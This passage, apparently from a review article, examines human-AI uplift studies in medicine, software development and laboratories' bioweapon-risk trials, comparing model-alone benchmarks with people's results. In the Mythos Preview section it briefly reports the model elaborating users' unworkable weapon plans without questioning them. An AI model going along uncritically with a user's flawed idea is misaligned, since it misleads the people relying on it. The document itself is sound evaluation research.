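Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without users would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

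Some of this mismatch is probably noise. There were only six exam questions about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage, so one answer could change a model's score by 10 to 17 percentage points. The large gap between exam scores and users' scores is more convincing, because the exam scores were higher in 56 of 60 comparisons.

The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructing it to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right care 57.3% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Their success at naming conditions had no relationship to real users' success, so a developer couldn't estimate it by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated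 score.

### ChatBench

The medical trial had only ten scenarios. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU, which also supplied HALIE's quiz. The questions covered conceptual physics, moral scenarios and three levels of mathematics. The models were GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

The main study had 650 online workers in the United States, who earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with one of the models. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two conditions for those nine. In "direct-to-AI" they could use the model immediately, and in "answer-first" they had to try the question alone before using the model. The full dataset, which includes two pilots, contains 7,336 conversations and about 144,000 answers, most of them from the models alone.

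The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "pair" columns show direct-to-AI first and answer-first second.

| Subject | GPT-4o's users alone | GPT-4o alone | Pair | Llama's users alone | Llama alone | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 / 90 | 81 | 88 | 86 / 90 |
| High school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 / 73 | 45 | 64 | 62 / 64 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 / 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 / 48 |
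| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 / 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 / 73 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 / 78 | 79 | 49 | 72 / 74 |

Unlike the medical trial, ChatBench mostly shows positive uplift. People using GPT-4o improved in every subject, by as much as 32 points in high school maths, while people using Llama appeared to get worse at moral scenarios. The moral scenarios results for both models could be due to chance. No pairing of person and model did significantly better in any subject than both the person alone and the model alone.

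GPT-4o never scored below the other model, though the two tied in elementary maths in the answer-first condition. But its average lead fell from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 points in direct-to-AI and 5 in answer-first. Chang and colleagues point out that a company might prefer a small model that runs on a phone if its users do almost as well with it.

The lead may have shrunk slightly less than that. Llama's users averaged 58% without help, against 55% for GPT-4o's users, so they needed less help from the model.

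Comparing two models of such different strength also can't show whether testing with users would change the ranking of similar models. The first pilot included a third model, GPT-4o-mini, but with 100 participants the researchers found no significant difference between it and GPT-4o, and they dropped GPT-4o-mini. Ranking similar models this way will require many participants.

### Why the right answer didn't arrive

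In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using a model and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. When a person and a model together failed on a question that the model always got right alone, it was usually because the model hadn't given the person the right answer. Across more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36%, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%.

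The users' wording seems to explain much of the result. In 69% of these conversations, the first real message wasn't a close rephrasing of the benchmark question. People often asked something related but ambiguous, or left out a number needed for the calculation. Across the whole study, only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user asks the question as written, the model answers and the user submits that answer.

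This is partly because the researchers disabled copying and pasting, to imitate someone who has a question in mind instead of on the screen. That makes sense for a health worry, but a student with a homework problem would probably paste it in and lose less information.

ChatBench also shows how much the result depends on how researchers test the model alone. Many leaderboards make a model answer with a single letter, which gives it no room to work through the problem. GPT-4o got 49% of the high school maths questions right when tested that way with a few examples, and 85% when it could write freely. Direct-to-AI users scored 70%, so synergy is +21 percentage points against the single-letter baseline and −15 against the free-writing one.

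Lee and colleagues used the single-letter method in HALIE, so the positive synergy they found in two subjects may partly reflect an unfairly low score for the models alone.

Even the free-text scores predicted users' scores on individual questions poorly. The correlation was about 0.45, while Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if users and models had the same underlying accuracy. Adding people's solo scores to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.55 in one condition and 0.63 in the other. The researchers also trained a simulated user on the conversations, and it predicted real users' results better than an untrained one.

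### Would real patients and newer models do better?

The participants in the medical trial weren't ill. They received a flat £2.25 and had to describe symptoms they had only read about. Real patients feel their symptoms and have a much stronger reason to get the answer right, but they may also be frightened or embarrassed. The control group had the same disadvantages, so the artificial setting better explains why scores were low in general than why the model users did worse.

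The models' solo scores were also artificial because they came from complete descriptions written by doctors, and patients rarely provide anything like that. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing step the "preformulation gap" and notes that doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study it cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

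The interfaces in the medical trial didn't require the models to take a history. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Google researchers, tested models that do. It randomly assigned 13,917 people, who described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app, to one of five versions of an AI system built on Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four asked for more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses.

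All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate. Among people who had a clinician's diagnosis, the system's top five suggestions included that diagnosis about 78% of the time when it asked standard medical questions and about 72% when it chose its own. That difference could be due to chance, so whether the system asks questions seems to matter more than which questions it asks.

This is good evidence that a better interface can recover much of the information that users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the system's list, not the user's decision, so the study doesn't show that patients reach the right conclusion. Patients must still choose from a list of five possibilities, and participants in the medical trial did that badly. Only 1,228 people reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers could not verify those reports.

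All the models in these studies are now old, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the medical trial with newer ones. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) is about how test format affects models' apparent mistakes in judging urgency, but it had no human participants.

Newer models may well ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly, in which case the 34.5% figure understates what people could achieve today. A higher score for a model working alone wouldn't prove this, because the older models already scored 94.9% alone on naming conditions, and most of the loss came when people used them.

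### HealthBench

OpenAI gives scores on HealthBench, its own medical benchmark, in its release reports. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes it as 5,000 synthetic conversations with no real patient data. The model under test writes a reply, and a grading model checks it against a weighted list of criteria from doctors. The score is the share of the available points that the reply earns.

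Suppose a reply can earn 10 points for recommending emergency care, 6 for asking when the pain began and 4 for using plain language. If it meets the first and third criteria, it scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. (These criteria are invented.)

This format is more realistic than an exam question, and it can reward a model for asking about missing facts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested that ability by removing information from 50 HealthBench conversations. How safe the models appeared depended on whether the judge was a person or a model from the same company. But HealthBench still evaluates the model alone, so a reply that correctly says "go to hospital" earns the points even if a real reader would stay at home.

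### A field study in Kenya

OpenAI has also supported a study of people using its models in medical care at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. Officers must acknowledge a red warning but can then ignore it.

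In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
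| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. That is a substantial improvement, but the doctors were judging notes, and a tool that gets officers to write fuller notes can make a visit look better even when the patient gets the same care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

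Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, officers often ignored the red warnings, and treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the software ran without showing officers its warnings. The larger effects in the table come from this later period, so they reflect the combination of GPT-4o, the interface and the coaching.

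OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and employed seven of the 18 authors. It published the results in July 2025 in a paper and a blog post, separately from any release report. By then it had released stronger models, including o3.

### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a second trial, which tested whether patients did better. The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

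Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no significant benefit, though it couldn't rule out a modest one.

Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Like the public in the Oxford trial, trained staff often failed to use good advice shown on the screen.

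One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. Such cases can matter greatly to a family but barely change an average. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions, and they decided not to extend theirs.

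## Trials with software developers

Measuring uplift seems easier in software than in medicine, because researchers can time a programmer and run the finished code to see whether it works, without putting patients at risk. By 2026, however, programmers who would agree to work without AI had become hard to find.

### RealHumanEval

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model that does better on coding benchmarks also makes programmers more productive. They built a website for programming with a model's help, and 243 people took part. The model helped either through autocomplete, suggesting the next piece of code as the person typed, or through chat.

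According to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024), the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven conditions: no model, autocomplete from one of three models, or chat with a version of one of the same three. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama. The tasks were mostly in Python and came with detailed descriptions and automatic tests. The survey reports 213 participants and six models, while Mozannar and colleagues report 243 and seven, so the survey probably describes an earlier version of the study.

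Programmers were more productive with models that scored higher on static benchmarks, in both autocomplete and chat. But the gains weren't proportional to the differences in score, so nobody could predict from two models' scores how much more the higher-scoring one would help.

A benchmark can therefore identify the more useful model, at least when the models are as far apart in ability as a small CodeLlama and GPT-3.5. The ten models in Copilot Arena were probably closer, and benchmarks barely predicted which model's suggestions programmers chose there.

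### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Most early experiments found that AI made programmers faster, but *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes weaknesses in them. One experiment found a 56% speed-up when developers wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles a lot of the models' training data. Studies of real work found that output rose by 14% to 51%, but they used measures such as lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), which AI can increase without any more work getting done.

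Becker and colleagues work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, whose code is public, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add. Tasks were supposed to take two hours at most.
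2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it for the project's normal review. They then reported the time they had spent, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

The trial assigned AI by task instead of by person, so each developer worked under both conditions and 16 people produced 246 comparable tasks. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

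When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was forbidden, they could use search engines but not generative AI.

Becker and colleagues measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

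Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this.

Nobody had expected a slowdown:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
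| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the work | −24% |
| The developers, after the work | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

After many hours with the tools, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster. They weren't bad at estimating in general, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI, as HALIE's crossword players had, even though the developers were professionals working on their own code.

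### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was over-optimism. Developers could have ignored the AI whenever it didn't help, but people who think a tool saves time will keep using it. Another was that the developers already knew their projects very well, which left little for the AI to add. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

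The other three concern the AI. It performed badly on large, complicated projects, lacked information about the unwritten rules that long-standing contributors follow, and was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

The researchers also labelled screen recordings in intervals of about ten seconds, and 84 hours of the recordings were good enough to analyse. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent that time writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the output, and they were idle slightly more often.

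Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, including cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. For the remaining ten, the evidence was mixed or missing. One of these is that developers may have been slower partly because they chose ease over speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the study. With only 246 tasks, the researchers could not test each explanation properly, and they call this part of the analysis speculative.

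The slowdown is well established for these developers and tools, but the confidence interval nearly reaches zero and the setting was unusual. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where they think AI might help a lot.

They also considered why benchmarks had made the tools look so capable. In several of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on their own, but they left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff reviewed 15 pull requests that agents had written alone and judged that none was ready to use. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one, and 26 minutes even for those that passed the tests.

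The problem persisted with later models. In a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers found that software project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

### When developers would not give up AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with the same method and newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data did not reliably show how much AI was now helping.

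The main reason was that more developers refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

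In an invented example of how this affects the estimate, a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes and the other four to 40.

| Tasks in the study | Time by hand | Time with AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten | 1,000 minutes | 730 minutes | −27% |
| Only the six with little to gain | 600 minutes | 570 minutes | −5% |

If a developer has ten tasks and keeps the four where AI would help most out of the study, the coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the other six. But the researchers measure a 5% saving when the developer's real saving across all ten is 27%. If the keenest users of AI refuse to join, the study also underestimates the saving for developers as a group.

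Some developers also abandoned tasks that they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks in that group. If developers mostly give up on slow tasks, those they finish without AI will be the quicker ones, and AI will look less helpful than it is.

METR calls its new estimates a likely lower bound for these reasons. That conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up, and in the first trial they were wrong about its average effect by about 40 percentage points. They may still be able to tell which tasks suit AI. But they may have withheld some tasks only because the work was tedious, and leaving those out would bias the result less.

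METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A developer who would put up with a day of work without AI for $150 an hour might refuse at $50, so the lower rate probably made both kinds of selection worse. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It can't confirm this from the experiment because the tools and the pay changed at the same time.

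Newer tools had also made developers' time harder to measure. A developer might spend five minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spend ten minutes checking the code. One developer might report 15 minutes for that task and another 55. This ambiguity mattered much less in the first trial, where developers had spent only 4% of their time waiting for AI.

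The new estimates are as follows:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new results suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out there being no effect. METR believes developers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because developers said so in conversation, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

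*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found an overall speed-up of about 6%. Adjusting for the kinds of tasks and developers that were probably missing from the experiment raised this to about 20%. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, so the 20% is a rough indication of how much selection could matter, not a best guess of the speed-up.

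METR considered assigning AI by developer, so that each person would use it for everything or not at all. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive sessions might persuade more people to do without AI. This seems reasonable for an experiment of a day or two, though it would lose much of the first trial's realism.

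### Estimates without a control group

Researchers can also ask people how AI has affected their work. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR itself gave reasons to doubt the size of the effect. One good reason is that developers in its first trial reported that AI tools had saved them 20% of their time, when the tools had slowed them down.

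Records of actual use don't depend on people's impressions. Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, to estimate an upper limit on their gains. Such records are plentiful, but they don't show how long the person would have taken without the agent, or whether they would have done the task at all.

The last point matters because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose that in 2021 a developer spent an eight-hour day fixing eight bugs, each worth one point to the company. With AI a fix takes 48 minutes, so the developer could fix ten in a day. A dashboard is worth ten points but takes 16 hours to build by hand, so it wasn't worth the time. With AI it takes four hours, and the developer now builds two a day.

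| Measure of uplift | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On old tasks | 10 bugs fixed in a day instead of 8 | 1.25 times |
| In value | 20 points in a day instead of 8 | 2.5 times |
| On new tasks | A dashboard in 4 hours instead of 16 | 4 times |

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) argues that the three measures should generally come in this order. It is easy to see why in the example. The developer could use AI just to fix bugs faster, so the value of a day must rise at least 1.25 times. If it rose more than four times, building dashboards by hand would already have paid better than fixing bugs, and the developer would have been doing that in 2021. (This assumes that twice as many dashboards are worth twice as much.)

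All three answers are correct, but quoting the uplift on new tasks as a gain in output exaggerates the gain. Anthropic, for example, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies a more than twofold uplift for individual researchers. His argument supports a large gain, but not one close to eightfold.

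METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

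The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. People worried about AI speeding up its own development probably care most about a company's pace of progress. But nobody ran an experiment in which some of Anthropic's teams had AI and others didn't, so the 80% is a judgement about causes.

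### Comparing two models instead of AI and no AI

If nobody will work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary the model. *Cyborg evals*, an online essay, proposed a study like this, in which people using the next generation of models compete with people using the current one. No participant has to give up AI, so the most enthusiastic users have no reason to avoid the study.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud. They randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as much as possible.

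Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. METR published this as an unpolished research note, with less review than its main research gets.

Arena's visitors had rated the same two models almost equally, with scores two points apart in September 2026. A stronger model's advantage has many more chances to appear in a day of technical work than in a single reply to a typical question. One pilot on one task can't establish how large the advantage is in general, but it's a good reason not to treat equal Arena scores as evidence of equal usefulness.

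The fixed task solves several of the earlier problems. Participants can't withhold the work that suits AI best, and they can't switch to a different kind of work. The script's running time is an objective measure, so researchers don't have to rely on participants' opinions of how much the model helped.

But the design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 worked twice as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 would work about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 halved people's speed, those with Fable 5 would be about 10% slower than people without AI. In both cases, the pilot would find that people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. The second case is very unlikely with these models, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the pilot.

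The speed-up can also make a small difference in results look large, because most optimisation gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose people with the older model take five hours to get the script down to 21 minutes and eight hours to get it down to 20, while people with the newer model take four hours and 4.4 hours. People with the newer model are then 1.8 times as fast at reaching 20 minutes, but only 1.25 times as fast at reaching 21.

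The measure counts only active human work, so a model that does more by itself between instructions has an advantage even if the person works no better. That is fair if human time is the scarce resource, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. It also makes the person's contribution hard to see, because an agent working alone might have done just as well. Nobody can calculate synergy without comparing the pair's results with the agent's alone.

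Making a script faster also has a clear numerical goal, which many research tasks lack. Using more tasks would help. Another online essay, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests using about 50 tasks that each take a person with AI an hour, at a cost of around $10,000 for every new model. Testing experts in a valuable field could cost ten times as much. The essay also suggests restoring the comparison with no AI by estimating how long each task would have taken a programmer in 2022. That would be cheap, but such estimates may be unreliable, because experts in the first METR trial predicted that AI would speed developers up when it actually slowed them down.

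### CentaurEval and tasks that need both partners

*CentaurEval*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, includes a condition without AI. The researchers recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates, partly because such people still write code unaided in exams and on practice sites. All also used coding agents regularly. Each participant attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and had an hour for each task.

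The tasks came from 45 templates that the researchers designed to be hard for a person or a model working alone. They combined an ordinary programming problem with vague requirements, complicated diagrams, badly documented old code or business-specific rules to make the models fail. They also added repetitive work and useful techniques that most courses don't teach, to slow down people without AI.

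They then tested each template on models and kept it only if a standard commercial model solved no more than one of 20 versions and none of several leading models solved more than one in ten.

| Condition | Tasks solved | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| The same, with a researcher fixing only procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
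| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| Person with Copilot | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

Uplift and synergy were both about 12 percentage points, because people alone did better than the model alone. Participants solved 28 of 90 tasks with Copilot and 17 of 90 without it. They gained little on the easy tasks (13 with Copilot and 11 without) and more on the medium ones (8 and 4) and hard ones (7 and 2). The overall difference is statistically significant, but the counts are too small to conclude much about each difficulty level.

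The researchers would have discarded any template that Claude Sonnet 4 and competing models handled well, just as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that models could answer. This selection rule guaranteed the model a low score, so the pairs' huge lead over it means little. Even people without AI solved more than six times as many tasks as the model did with a researcher's help.

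The gain over people working alone is a real finding, because the screening tested only models. Students with Copilot could have done no better than students without it, or even worse, like METR's developers. But the researchers had deliberately filled the tasks with work that AI does well and set a time limit, which made a gain much more likely. The experiment shows that people and AI can achieve more together on some tasks than either does alone, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are in a programmer's job. It also doesn't support the researchers' stronger claim that pairs solved tasks neither partner could solve alone, because people without AI solved nearly a fifth of theirs.

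The researchers acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. They tested models available in July 2025. By April 2026, METR was reporting that agents could complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. A current agent might solve many of the 45 templates without help. Uplift could then be much larger than 12 points while synergy disappeared. Anyone can test how well current agents do alone, because the researchers released a fixed set of 450 tasks for that purpose. Updating the score for people and AI together would require new participants, some of whom would again have to work without AI.

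## Uplift trials in laboratories' safety reports

Frontier laboratories sometimes pay people to attempt the same task with and without a model, mostly to find out whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Biological weapons get the most attention. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models might soon provide "novice uplift", meaning they could help people with little scientific training make such weapons (Fortune, 2025).

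Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview defines a threshold called CB-1, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. Testing the model alone can't establish whether it crosses this threshold, because that depends on what those people could already do without the model, and on whether they know what to ask it and notice when it is wrong. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 22%, which shows that it knows a lot of virology, but not that a beginner could make use of it.

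Participants can't attempt the dangerous task itself, so they write plans or practise on harmless laboratory work. Participants usually get a version of the model without its safety training or filters, because the aim is to measure how much it could help if those protections failed. The baseline needs care because ordinary search engines now give AI answers. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools people had in 2023.

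### Anthropic's trials with written plans

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a trial in which small groups had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the model giving serious help with such weapons, and released it with stricter protections as a precaution.

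A ratio like this is sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had scored 35%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of only 1.8 times. With fewer than a dozen people in a group, one or two unusually good participants can raise its score by that much.

The April 2026 Mythos Preview card reports two trials. In one, PhD biologists with no experience of weapons work had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point scale and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be a notable result.

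| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent, without a person | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six people who had only the internet. So Mythos Preview provided uplift on this task, but no protocol would have worked as written, and even the best had two critical failures.

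The last row of the table allows an estimate of synergy, which is rare in these trials. The agent alone had very slightly fewer failures than the biologists who used the same model. With five runs and 12 people, the gap is far too small to mean anything, and the agent had extra tools. Still, there is no sign that PhD biologists improved the written protocol. If that holds up, evaluating the model alone could estimate the quality of such protocols fairly well, and people would be needed mainly to show whether anyone can carry them out. Anthropic warns that there is a large gap between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out in a laboratory.

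The table also shows how noisy these trials are. People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the other groups had three. This may explain part of the difference, and chance could easily explain the rest.

In the other trial, ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Several outside experts graded each plan. No plan was both credible and much improved by the model in a way that set it apart from plans written with earlier models, though even one such plan would have made the result notable. The graders found technical gaps even in the best plans, and cases where the model had elaborated a user's unworkable idea without questioning it.

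Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the trial can't show how much better or worse the plans would have been without the model. The graders had to judge the uplift from the finished plans. They concluded that the results were in line with those of earlier models, but no group used an earlier model at the same time for comparison.

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model at length and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave information that saves an expert meaningful time. Several specialists concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that this may be because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Novices in a trial would have the same problem when they rate how much a model helped them.

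No decision clearly depended on either trial. The protocol trial fell well short of its benchmark, but Mythos Preview passed the benchmarks on several automated tests, and the specialists' median rating was high enough to count as a sign of CB-1 capability. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident either way and applied the protections for CB-1 regardless. It withheld the model from general release, but it did so because of the model's skill at hacking, and it said its safety policy hadn't required this.

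The scenario trial mattered more for a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons far more destructive than known ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed that threshold, partly because no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings.

### When Anthropic may leave a trial out

In September 2026 Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with and without safeguards. The card allows Anthropic to omit uplift trials, which are expensive, for models that "do not push the frontier", because the trials are "unlikely to produce results that would change the risk assessment".

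This is sensible if a trial's only purpose is to decide which protections to apply. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as though they had crossed CB-1, so a new trial with novices could at most confirm that choice, unless Anthropic were willing to remove protections after a reassuring result.

The rule is less convincing if a trial is also supposed to show how much the risk is growing. Suppose each of five releases helps people 15% more than the one before. No single release looks like a large increase, but together they roughly double the effect. The laboratory also decides for itself which models push the frontier, and it has to base that decision largely on model-alone evaluations.

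For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran a tabletop exercise with Frontier Design Group to test whether a model could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with PhDs, two of them plant pathologists and three general microbiologists, each worked with a specialist in using language models. They had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The defensive task let Anthropic run the test without asking anyone to design a weapon.

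The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists could largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed.

Every team had the model, so the exercise has no control group. To show that the model closed the gap between specialists and generalists, the researchers would need to know how large the gap is without it. If specialists would have scored 70 and generalists 40 without the model, and both score about 75 with it, the model removed a 30-point gap. But if generalists would have scored 68, there was hardly any gap to remove. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model, which suggests a large effect, but the developers in METR's first trial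 also believed that AI had helped them, when it had slowed them down.

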